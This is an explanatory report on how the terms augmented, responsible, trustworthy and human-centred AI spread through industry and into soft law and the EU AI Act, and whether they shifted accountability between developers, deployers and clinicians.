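# Industry vocabulary and its influence on early AI regulation

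## The four terms and what it means to assign accountability

Since about 2016, technology companies and governments have used the same few adjectives for the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) they favour: augmented, responsible, trustworthy and human-centred. The words appear in corporate principles, product pages, ethics guidelines, technical standards and legislation, including the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Some critics suspect that companies supplied the vocabulary to soften the rules, or to shift blame onto the people who use AI. Everyone may also simply have picked up the same fashionable words. Choosing between these explanations requires first separating the several things that "responsibility" for an AI system covers, because a word can spread widely without changing any of them.

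### The terms in use

Augmented intelligence is a name for AI that presents it as helping human judgement rather than replacing it. IBM, the company most associated with the term, wrote in its January 2017 AI principles that the purpose of its AI was to augment human intelligence. Two years later the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American spy agencies, called its AI plan "A Strategy for Augmenting Intelligence Using Machines", a pun on the other meaning of "intelligence".

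Responsible AI means AI developed and used under processes that an organisation adopts to limit harm. "Responsible" describes the organisation's conduct more than the software. Microsoft published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook for its product teams, in June 2022. The US Department of Defense issued a Responsible AI strategy in the same month.

The term "trustworthy AI" moves attention to the system, which must meet a stated list of requirements. The best-known list comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people whom the European Commission appointed to advise on its AI strategy. Under the group's 2019 guidelines, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and seven more detailed requirements follow from that. In 2020, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte launched a "Trustworthy AI" framework for its clients, with six headings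 of its own.

Human-centred AI, or "human-centric" AI in EU texts, is AI designed around human needs and values. Google's People + AI Research team used the phrase in a 2019 guidebook for product designers. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council defined it in a glossary, the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, whose second edition dates from 2024. In that definition, the human-centric approach "prioritizes enhancing human capabilities rather than replacing them", which is roughly what IBM meant by "augmented". The glossary's entry for trustworthy AI combines the expert group's three components with a list of characteristics from an American framework, and extends trustworthiness to every process and actor in a system's life cycle. That extension covers most of what companies call responsible AI, so the four terms overlap even where officials tried to define them.

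### Soft law, standards and statute

The main official texts followed one another fairly quickly. In June 2016 the White House asked for public comments on the future of AI, and IBM was among the companies that replied. The expert group's guidelines followed in April 2019. A month later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles for the "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024 and amended it two years later through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), just before the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

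These texts differ greatly in legal force. The guidelines, the OECD principles and the NIST framework are soft law, meaning they are voluntary and no court enforces them directly. The expert group turned its guidelines into a self-assessment checklist, which the European Commission offers to developers and users who want to apply the requirements. A company that ignores the checklist breaks no law. Soft law can still matter indirectly, for instance when a public buyer writes it into a contract.

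A statute is binding, and authorities and courts can enforce it, but not every sentence in it creates a duty. EU laws open with numbered recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles and help courts interpret them, but a company cannot violate a recital. A term can therefore enter the recitals of the AI Act without necessarily obliging anyone to do anything.

Technical standards sit in between. A standard is a voluntary document, usually drafted in committees where industry experts do much of the work. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, describes slow progress on these standards. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They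 missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. For general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, the Commission points companies to a voluntary code of practice instead. It presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but following the code brings no presumption of compliance.

### The chain from developer to patient

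The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role and defines the roles in *Article 3*, which the European Commission publishes online. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Early drafts of the Act called the deployer the "user".

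A hospital might buy a tool for reading chest scans that a vendor built on an AI laboratory's general-purpose model. The laboratory is the provider of the model, the vendor is the provider of the system, and the hospital is the deployer. A radiologist on the hospital's staff works under its authority and normally has no separate role in the Act, but one who runs her own practice could be a deployer. The roles depend on what an organisation does, so a hospital that commissions a tool and puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider, with a provider's duties. The wording is less clear about how much control the hospital must have over an outside developer for this to apply.

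The Act's collective term "operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, but not patients, who are at the end of the chain. Article 3 uses the phrase "affected persons" in its definition of AI literacy, but the Act does not define the phrase itself.

### Duty, enforcement and liability

In this report, accountability covers who must do something about an AI system, who can enforce that duty, and who pays when the system causes harm. All three questions arise if, for example, a hospital's AI tool marks a scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and a tumour goes untreated for eight months.

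The AI Act gives duties to both the vendor and the hospital when medical AI counts as high-risk, as it generally does if it needs outside certification. The vendor must manage risks, document the system, give the hospital usable information about its limits and protect the system against attack. It must also design for human oversight, meaning that a person can watch, override or stop the system. The hospital must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. Because the duty of oversight is divided, it matters in practice which party failed to do its part. A radiologist who could not see how uncertain the tool was is in a different position from one who ignored a warning.

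Under the amended Act, the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply only from 2 August 2028. Until then, the vendor's obligations come mainly from the older law on medical devices. A tool already on the market at that date comes under the new duties only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged 2027 product without the high-risk duties ever applying to it.

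Other bodies handle enforcement. Before the tool goes on sale, an independent certifier (in EU terms, a notified body) will usually have assessed it. Afterwards, a national market surveillance authority can demand documents, order the vendor to withdraw the product, and seek fines, which for most breaches of an operator's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the same corporate group makes both the tool and the underlying model, supervision can pass to the Commission's AI Office, though sectoral authorities keep some cases. The patient may complain to an authority, but she cannot make it act, and she receives nothing from a fine. The AI Office's fines go into the EU's general budget. Enforcement doesn't require harm, so an authority could fine the hospital for having nobody competent to oversee the tool even if every scan had been read correctly.

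Liability is the part the patient is likely to care about, but the AI Act has no rules on compensating her, so she would have to sue under other law. A negligence claim against the radiologist or the hospital depends on whether a competent professional would have caught the tumour. A claim against the vendor can rest on product liability, which requires her to show that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. The hospital may also have agreed by contract to bear losses that the vendor would otherwise pay.

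The three parts are connected. Under the revised directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, so removing a duty from the vendor can make the patient's case harder. But the parts can fall on different parties. The vendor may have met every requirement while the hospital's insurer pays for the radiologist's mistake. Anyone who claims that a word "shifted accountability" should be able to name which part shifted, and between whom.

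### Testing a claim of influence

Four questions separate a claim of influence from a resemblance.

1. Did firms coin or promote the term? Coining and promoting are different things, and the dates matter. Deloitte's framework came out a year after the expert group's guidelines, so it cannot have been the source of their title.

2. Is there a documented route into the official text? A route might be a company's submission whose wording turns up in the next draft, or a citation. The transatlantic glossary is unusually easy to check. Its compilers took comments for four weeks in late 2023, received 34 contributions, and listed sources beside the definitions. For human-centric AI the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council credited the expert group's guidelines and two researchers, Gry Hasselbalch (herself one of the compilers) and Ben Shneiderman. No company is on that list. Company employees did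 sit on the expert group, however, so the trail has to go back at least one more step.

3. Does the term do legal work there? One can strike the word out and see whether anybody's obligations change. Article 3 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains 68 definitions, and none of the four terms is among them. "Human-centric and trustworthy AI" appears in the Act's statement of purpose, where it may colour interpretation. Redefine "provider", and a company can gain or lose a whole set of duties.

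4. Did a duty move, and was the term the cause? This requires the rules before and after, and then some reason to prefer the word over the other explanations, such as bargaining between institutions or a change in the technology.

A shared word is not enough to answer any of these questions. "Responsible" and "trustworthy" are ordinary English words, and two organisations can choose them independently. Officials and company staff also read the same papers and sit on the same committees, and a term can pass from government to business as easily as from business to government. Organisations may also use the same term to mean different things. The expert group's definition of trustworthy AI requires it to be lawful, but a company can use the phrase without that condition.

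Duties can also change while the words stay the same. The 2026 amendment opens by restating the AI Act's aim of promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI", but it postponed the high-risk duties and weakened another duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understand AI, and now have to support that understanding. The amendment also moved machinery from Section A of the Act's first annex to Section B. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A but mostly not to those in Section B, for which separate product laws are supposed to adopt equivalent requirements later.

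Medical devices nearly went the same way. In *Medical AI at Risk* (March 2026), Health Action International warned that under amendments then before the European Parliament, medical AI would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the meaningful obligations behind it. That was a campaign group's judgement of a draft, but a law can keep a label while removing the duties attached to it. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One?*, written during the negotiations, the lawyers Sofia Palmieri and Henrik Nolte argued that clinicians would still have to interpret the tools and handle the difficult cases, with no guarantee that vendors had designed for meaningful oversight. Their forecast was plausible, since reducing a vendor's duties does not reduce a doctor's professional duties.

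According to MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, the Parliament supported moving the AI requirements fully into device law, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep the AI Act directly applicable and prevailed. Team-NB, an association of the certifiers, confirmed that the requirements still apply directly. So the duty stayed where it was because the Council out-bargained the Parliament, and nothing in these accounts suggests that any of the four terms influenced the outcome.

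The manufacturers then turned to a parallel reform of medical device law. The Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that the Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that reform on 3 December 2026. On the same day the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies with a commercial interest in more testing, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The vendor of the hospital's scan reader may still be released from the high-risk duties before they apply to it.

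## Arguments that a word can move responsibility, and replies

The four terms seem to have played no part in the dispute over medical devices, but critics of the vocabulary think word choice can sometimes matter. Their explanation of how it matters differs from term to term, and they rarely set it out as premises and a conclusion. Doing so is useful because the weakest step is often one the critic has left unstated.

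### "Trustworthy" and the missing maker

The argument about "trustworthy AI" runs roughly as follows.

1. Trustworthiness, in the strict sense, belongs to people and institutions, because only they can make a commitment and break it.
2. "Trustworthy AI" attributes this quality to a machine.
3. People who accept the phrase will ask whether the machine deserves their trust, and will pay less attention to whoever built it.
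4. The phrase therefore weakens the pressure to put duties on the builder.

The first premise comes from moral philosophy. Annette Baier argued in the 1980s that trust differs from reliance because trust can be betrayed, while someone who merely relies on a thing can only be disappointed. A driver whose brakes fail has a complaint against the manufacturer or the garage, not against the brakes. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group, objected to its chosen phrase on these grounds.

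One reply is that people often say they trust their cars, and nobody concludes that the manufacturer is no longer responsible. Using "trustworthy" to mean "reliable" is not a philosophical error. Official texts can also extend the word to people, as the transatlantic glossary does. The expert group's guidelines had already done so, in a passage quoted in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens, 2024).

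So the third premise is the one to test. *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022) reviewed roughly 100 guidelines and found no agreement on who or what people were supposed to trust, or on what makes AI trustworthy. The guidelines connected the word with transparency, safety, fairness, privacy and even economic growth, and Reinhardt warns that it is turning into an umbrella term for everything considered good. IBM's text included the line "we don't blindly trust those who can't explain their reasoning", which applies an expectation about people to software. Very few guidelines treated who developed a system as relevant to trusting it.

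The critics would predict that last finding, but it concerns what the guidelines left out, and people who read the guidelines may think of the developer anyway. Experiments in which readers see the same failure described with different adjectives would be better evidence. If readers blame the developer equally whichever adjective they see, the third premise fails.

Another version of the argument doesn't require anyone to be confused about the nature of trust. A word is polysemous when it has several related meanings. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) call polysemy strategic when speakers gain from keeping two meanings available: a rich everyday one that impresses people, and a narrow technical one to retreat to when someone objects. They call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting". Their appendix, which translates AI terms into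 literal descriptions, reduces trustworthiness to reliability on specific benchmarks. A vendor could sell a hospital a "trustworthy" scan reader on the everyday meaning and, after it misses a tumour, say that the word only ever referred to test scores.

LaCroix and colleagues require only that the speaker could foresee the misunderstanding, not that the speaker intended to deceive. This is a reasonable ethical standard, but it makes the charge hard to disprove, because almost any technical use of an ordinary word can foreseeably be misread. A retreat from the broad meaning to the narrow one is easier to observe. It would be good evidence for the argument if a company advertised with the broad meaning and then relied on the narrow one in a court filing, and evidence against it if a company stood by the broad meaning when this cost it money. For now, there is little support for applying the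 argument to the four terms. Most of the paper's examples are words such as "hallucination", "agent" and "alignment". Trustworthiness appears only in two lists, and "responsible" and "human-centred" are not among the examples.

Vagueness can also help the people who want binding rules. Stamboliev and Christiaens call "trustworthy AI" an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word with a meaning open enough that groups with conflicting demands can unite behind it. In the expert group, lawyers could emphasise "lawful", ethicists "ethical" and industry engineers "robust". On this reading, the coalition needed the vagueness to stay together, and enforceable rules were left to later legislation.

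The same two authors doubt that the coalition was one of equals. They find that the guidelines take AI development as given and bring in ethics afterwards. The guidelines discuss tensions between ethical principles, but not between ethics and profit. The "you" in the draft assessment list can only be an owner or manager of a company working with AI. Even when everyone agrees on a vague word, one party may still decide what it means.

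The voluntary guidelines of 2019 came before a binding Act, which fits the more hopeful reading but is weak evidence for it. Drafting records would strengthen the evidence if they showed legislators turning the guidelines' requirements into binding articles. If the requirements survived only in recitals and voluntary checklists, the critics would have the better case.

### "Responsible" and the firm as its own judge

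An organisation that practises "responsible AI" decides for itself which conduct qualifies. It writes the principles, runs the reviews and announces the results. The argument assumes that legislators accept these processes as a sufficient safeguard. If they do, they have less reason to create duties that an outsider can enforce, and accountability becomes an internal matter.

The best-known form of the complaint is ethics washing, the use of ethical language to appear responsible while avoiding binding rules. Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) is an early statement of it. One of his examples, reproduced in DataEthics.eu's *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation*, is a 2018 conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the company receiving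 the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

The speaker was certainly trying to move responsibility, but her language probably didn't move any. Britain's data protection regulator had already ruled in 2017 against the hospital trust that supplied the records, because the law made the trust responsible for them.

Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) agrees that companies have used the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation. Parviainen's *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* reports the same suspicion about large technology companies' promotion of "trustworthy AI". But Bietti also criticises "ethics bashing", in which critics dismiss moral argument altogether because companies have misused it. For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020), Taylor and Dencik interviewed activists, scholars and people in industry, and found that firms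 vary considerably in how they use ethics.

To prove ethics washing in a particular case, one would want to show that a company cited its own principles as a reason not to adopt a proposed binding rule, and that legislators yielded. A company that publishes principles and also supports the rule is a counterexample.

Interviews inside companies suggest that the internal processes are fairly weak. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. These staff had little authority over products. They often established release reviews, documentation and reusable tools, but these did not necessarily change the products. Organisational researchers call this gap decoupling. Product teams were more willing to act when the ethics staff could present a concern as one of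 legal compliance or product quality.

This supports the critics' view that self-regulation achieves little by itself. It also suggests that outside regulation helps responsible-AI staff, because they can threaten their colleagues with it. The interviews don't show whether any legislator mistook the internal process for a substitute for regulation.

Even after a law passes, the organisations it regulates may come to supply its meaning, a process the sociologist Lauren Edelman called legal endogeneity in *Working Law* (2016). Her evidence came from American employment law, where civil rights statutes banned discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread as the proper way to comply. Judges then increasingly took such procedures as evidence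 that an employer had obeyed the law, sometimes without asking whether the procedures worked. Ahlawat and colleagues cite a similar argument by the legal scholar Ari Waldman about privacy, where companies produce extensive documentation and consumers get weak protection.

Edelman's mechanism would apply to AI if a law demanded "appropriate" risk management, a company's responsible-AI office decided what was appropriate, and an authority accepted the office's paperwork. Legislators can guard against this by specifying results that a regulator can check. If an authority cleared a company on its documents without checking how its system performed, that would be evidence for the mechanism. A fine for a company with immaculate documents would be evidence against it. Nobody can test this yet on the AI Act's high-risk duties, which have been postponed.

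Defenders of the vocabulary can answer that critics can quote a company's promises back at it. In 2019 Google set up an outside council to advise on the responsible development of AI. It dissolved the council about a week later, after employees objected to one of the members, but took on no new duty to anyone. Specific promises can have legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, and a claim such as "we do not sell your data" can be shown to be false. It is much harder to show that a company was lying when it said it was committed to responsible AI. The defenders' answer would be more convincing with a case in which a published AI principle cost a company money or forced it to change a product.

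### "Augmented" and the person who signs off

A system that augments human judgement only advises, and a person decides. Whoever makes a decision is responsible for it, so the person, not the developer, is responsible. This argument relies on the unstated premise that the person has enough knowledge and control to make the decision her own.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has disputed that premise for years. A summary of one of her talks, the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, describes a prevailing rhetoric in which robots will work alongside people rather than replace them, and a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. This is very close to IBM's idea of augmentation. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that shared control often works out badly for the human. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash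 to protect the driver, a human in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her clearest case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, two of whom had flown mostly highly automated aircraft, put the plane into a stall and failed to recover. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. The rules for certifying autopilots also put the focus on pilots. An autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when a handover went wrong, only the pilot could be said to have failed.

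American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and Elish notes that this wording has stayed the same for decades. Automation took over much of the control, but legal responsibility stayed with the pilot. If the word "augmented" has a similar effect in medicine, it may help keep a duty on doctors after they lose much of the control, and comparing legal texts from before and after that loss would show no change.

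Elish limits her argument to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not address legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and patients and families sued the manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had been at work for months before the story became public. She therefore expects crumple zones to form mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. Her account would be too weak if operators were still blamed after a long investigation had cleared them, and wrong if they usually escaped blame even in the first week. Nobody called the technology "augmented" in the accidents she studies, so they show that operators can be blamed, but not that a label causes it.

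Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green first argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Police in London, for instance, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges do depart from algorithmic advice, but often to detain defendants whom the tool recommended for release.

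His second claim is that oversight rules shift blame from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff, and let the leaders and vendors "have it both ways". Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but when the public objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. But the companies and the police leadership had made the more important decision, which was to put an unreliable tool into use.

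Green accepts that his first claim is open to revision. He says that how far better design can improve oversight is "an open empirical question". Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors by a child-welfare screening tool, and people can do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Trials in which reviewers reliably caught mistakes under ordinary working conditions would refute his first claim. They would not entirely refute the second, since Green thinks leaders and vendors would escape too much of the blame even if oversight worked.

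The other reply is that regulators and judges can tighten a law's terms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and on a literal reading an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone rubber-stamp the output. European data protection authorities responded that token human involvement is not enough to avoid it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By contrast, none of the policies that Green surveyed precisely defines "meaningful."

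The AI Act, adopted after Green wrote, addresses part of his complaint by dividing the duty of oversight between vendor and hospital. Whether this protects the radiologist will depend on enforcement. Penalties against vendors for tools that nobody could realistically supervise would count against the argument about "augmented". Contracts, disciplinary decisions and judgments that hold doctors responsible for errors they could not have detected would support the crumple zone idea, though someone would still have to show that the word contributed to these outcomes.

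### "Human-centred" and the absent duty-holder

"Human-centred" identifies the people who are supposed to benefit, but not who owes them a duty. A government or company can therefore promise to put people first without obliging anybody to do so.

It is true that an adjective does not name a duty-holder, but this proves less than the other arguments because nobody expects an adjective to do so. "Clean water" does not name one either, so a water law names the utility, just as the AI Act names providers and deployers. The argument could at most explain why a duty never came into existence, not how one passed from a developer to a doctor.

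The concern that the phrase "human-centred AI" moves responsibility would be more serious if a later version of a draft law replaced a provision naming a responsible party with a commitment to human-centred AI. The phrase is only decorative if adding or removing it changes no one's obligations.

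## Where the terms came from: company papers and counts of documents

Each of the four terms has its roots in earlier ideas from computing, security engineering, research policy or industrial design. Technology companies did not invent those ideas, and mostly began applying the terms to AI between about 2015 and 2018. The promotion of a term is still worth tracing separately from its origin, because a company with a large marketing budget can make an obscure phrase familiar and change how people understand it.

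### Augmented intelligence

The idea that machines might amplify human thinking dates from the 1950s. *Augmented Intelligence*, from the engineering association IEEE, traces it to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In 1960 the American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider described a "symbiosis" between people and computers. In *Augmented intelligence vs. artificial intelligence* (2017), Raghu Santanam, an information systems professor, quotes Licklider's prediction that people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. The full sentence limits this to a "fairly long interim". Licklider thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of its work.

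Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, supplied the verb "augment". His 1962 report for the US Air Force, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He treated the person, computer, working methods and training as one system, and wanted to improve all of it. He was proposing a research programme, and the report has little to do with who is responsible for a machine's mistakes.

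In a November 2023 paper, IBM credits the idea behind "augmented intelligence" to Licklider and Engelbart. The company's contribution was to use the term as a name for what it sold. John Kelly, then head of IBM Research, did this in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an undated article for the CRA, an association of computing research organisations. Kelly counts 60 years from the coining of "artificial intelligence" in 1955, so he probably wrote it in about 2015. He argued that the technology's future would be "cognitive, not 'artificial'", and that it involved no machine sentience or autonomy.

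IBM took this vocabulary to the American government the following year. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments of up to 2,000 words by 22 July in its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The White House (2016) counted 161 responses. According to Santanam, IBM's response presented "cognitive computing" as the company's particular approach to augmented intelligence.

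In the closing section of its response, which WRAL TechWire reproduced, IBM urged policy makers to take a "people-centered" approach to AI for "Intelligence Augmentation", and to make cognitive computing "the main thrust" of AI policy. "Cognitive" was IBM's marketing term for Watson, its AI product line, so the company was asking the government to organise its policy around a category that IBM was selling. IBM also called the risks of AI "often overstated". It made four recommendations, none of which would have moved a duty from a developer to a user: a fact-based public dialogue, social and economic policies that would help AI spread, education programmes, and long-range research.

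Other organizations besides IBM used the language of augmentation in the submissions that OSTP published as *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Microsoft wrote of designing AI "to augment human capabilities", and the American College of Radiology hoped that AI would augment radiologists. The idea also reached the White House under IBM's brand through the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions and described its new IBM Watson AI XPRIZE as a contest for "human-AI collaborations".

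Not everyone friendly to the industry agreed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed most new AI regulation, criticised a federal robotics programme for funding only robots that work with people, arguing that robots that replace workers bring greater economic benefits in the long run. Promoting augmentation was therefore a choice that some firms made.

In January 2017 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, presented three principles (purpose, transparency and skills) at the World Economic Forum in Davos. IBM's blog post *Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era* reproduces them. The first states that the purpose of IBM's AI is "to augment human intelligence", and adds that cognitive systems will remain "within human control". Under transparency, the company promised to disclose when it was applying AI and where the main data and expertise came from. It also promised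 that clients would keep ownership of their business models. These are real commitments, mostly to IBM's customers, but the principles do not specify which human will be in control or mention liability.

Rometty's main worry at Davos seems to have been jobs. Zillman's *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover* (*Fortune*, 2017) reports that she talked about augmentation when an interviewer asked what would be left for humans to do. She also disliked the term "artificial intelligence" because it "carries some baggage". According to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Designed to Augment Human Ability and Opportunity* (2017), it was Microsoft's Satya Nadella who asked how to assign responsibility for decisions by algorithms that humans had not written. He called this one of many open questions. So there is good evidence that IBM promoted "augmented"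 to calm fears of unemployment, but little from this period that it did so to escape blame.

The phrase was also reaching defence officials. In the same month Defense One (2017), a news site for that audience, ran a sponsored article on cognitive systems and human-machine collaboration. The advertiser took examples from the White House's October 2016 report, including one in which a weaker chess computer with a human partner beats a stronger computer.

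IBM later connected augmentation with responsibility more explicitly. In *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI*, the company's Responsible Technology Board writes that AI which augments people "maintains human responsibility for decisions". IEEE similarly uses the term for systems in which a person makes the final decision. This shift from Engelbart's idea of helping people think better brings the term much closer to the argument that a radiologist who signs off on a scan must answer for it. It doesn't settle who is responsible, since that could include IBM's own engineers, and the board also wants human accountability "across the AI lifecycle".

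### Trustworthy AI

"Trustworthy" came to AI from computer security. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense published criteria for grading the security features of "trusted" computer systems. *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report from the National Research Council, called a networked system trustworthy if it did what people expected despite faults, operator errors and attacks. Engineers were describing machines as trustworthy long before philosophers complained about the phrase "trustworthy AI".

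Microsoft turned the word into a corporate programme. In January 2002, after computer worms had spread through its products, Bill Gates told employees in a memo that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. If they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, they were to fix the problem. Microsoft then interrupted work on Windows to train thousands of developers. The programme changed what engineers had to do, but Microsoft's licences continued to disclaim most liability for defects, so a customer who lost data to a worm was in much the same legal position as before.

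By 2016 several organisations were using the word for AI, with different meanings. Microsoft wrote in its submission to OSTP that AI systems must "be deemed trustworthy by individuals and society at large". It added that people would expect "AI systems and those who run them" to be fair, transparent and accountable. That wording includes some people as well as the systems, although "those who run them" describes a hospital using the software better than the vendor that built it.

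In the same file, researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which works largely for the American government, used "trustworthy intelligent systems" more narrowly, to mean systems that engineers could check for safety mathematically. They first proved theorems about which actions would be safe, then searched for cases in which the system's decisions violated the theorems. This meaning of "trustworthy" involves a definite procedure that developers can follow and outsiders can check. The researchers had applied it to a collision avoidance system for aircraft, whose decision tables had more than a million states, and found dangerous situations that ordinary simulation would have missed.

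IBM also used the vocabulary of trust. Its researcher Guru Banavar summarised the company's response for the public in *Charting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wrote that society would first need to trust AI the way people learn to trust a cash machine or a car's brakes: "we trust things that behave as we expect them to." Annette Baier called this reliance. Banavar was fairly open about using "trust" in that weaker sense, which counts against the suspicion that the industry always wanted people to treat software as a moral partner.

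Two years later the phrase was common in company material. Microsoft's book *The Future Computed*, from January 2018, listed principles that would make AI trustworthy, and that autumn IBM released software for detecting bias under the heading of "trusted AI". The European Commission's expert group published its draft guidelines in December 2018. Companies therefore used the word for AI at least two years before the expert group did, but so did a laboratory that builds systems for the government. All of them could draw on the older language of computer security. The expert group contributed a definition with a list of requirements.

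### Responsible AI

The closest precursor to "responsible AI" is "responsible innovation", a phrase from research policy. American officials spoke of the responsible development of nanotechnology in the early 2000s, when they feared that the public would reject it the way Europeans had rejected genetically modified crops. In 2011 René von Schomberg, an official at the European Commission, defined responsible research and innovation as a process in which researchers and society become responsive to each other. The Commission made it a theme of its research funding from 2014.

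In an influential 2013 paper, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described responsible innovation as taking care of the future through "collective stewardship" of science. They asked researchers and funders to anticipate consequences, question their own assumptions, include the public and change course in response. Responsibility in this sense is shared by many people and concerns the future. This is a sensible way to run a research programme, but it doesn't help a patient find out who will pay for a missed tumour. The OECD's later phrase "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" seems to derive from this idea, though the similar wording alone doesn't prove it.

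The US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American business, used the phrase "responsible AI" in its submission to OSTP. Writing about biased data, it called creating responsible AI "one of the open challenges" and suggested that the federal government help by releasing better datasets.

The same submission comes close to what critics call ethics washing. The Chamber praised companies such as Google for setting up ethics boards that "go beyond legal compliance", and argued that "broad, overarching regulation" of AI would be a mistake. But it based that argument on the claims that existing laws already covered AI and that the technology was too young for general rules, neither of which depends on the phrase "responsible AI".

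The Center for Data Innovation recommended "responsibility by design", under which developers would look for bad data and badly designed algorithms as they built a system. The think tank credited the phrase to Terrell McSweeny, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, but used it to argue against regulation that would make companies disclose their software. It preferred responsibility by design partly because this "would allow companies to better police themselves", although regulators could still audit a system if there was evidence of harm. Groups other than business lobbyists also used the language of responsibility. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote about creating AI "responsibly" and wanted at least 5% of AI funding to go to safety and related research.

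After 2016 companies made "responsible AI" into a job title, a department and a service. The consulting firm Accenture had an executive in charge of responsible AI from 2017 and sold advice on it to clients. Google published its AI principles in June 2018, along with technical advice on responsible practices, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Academics such as the computer scientist Virginia Dignum were developing the term over the same years, so its popularity is not due to companies alone. But companies gave the term a lasting place in their organisations, and a company can point to its responsible-AI team without saying whether that team has the power to stop a product.

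### Human-centred AI

One early version of "human-centred" technology came from the labour movement. Mike Cooley, an engineer and trade unionist at the British manufacturer Lucas Aerospace, argued in his 1980 book *Architect or Bee?* that new machines should preserve the skill and judgement of their operators. In the following years, European researchers tried to design factory systems that did this. Cooley also cared about who would hold power at work, which companies that later used the phrase rarely mention.

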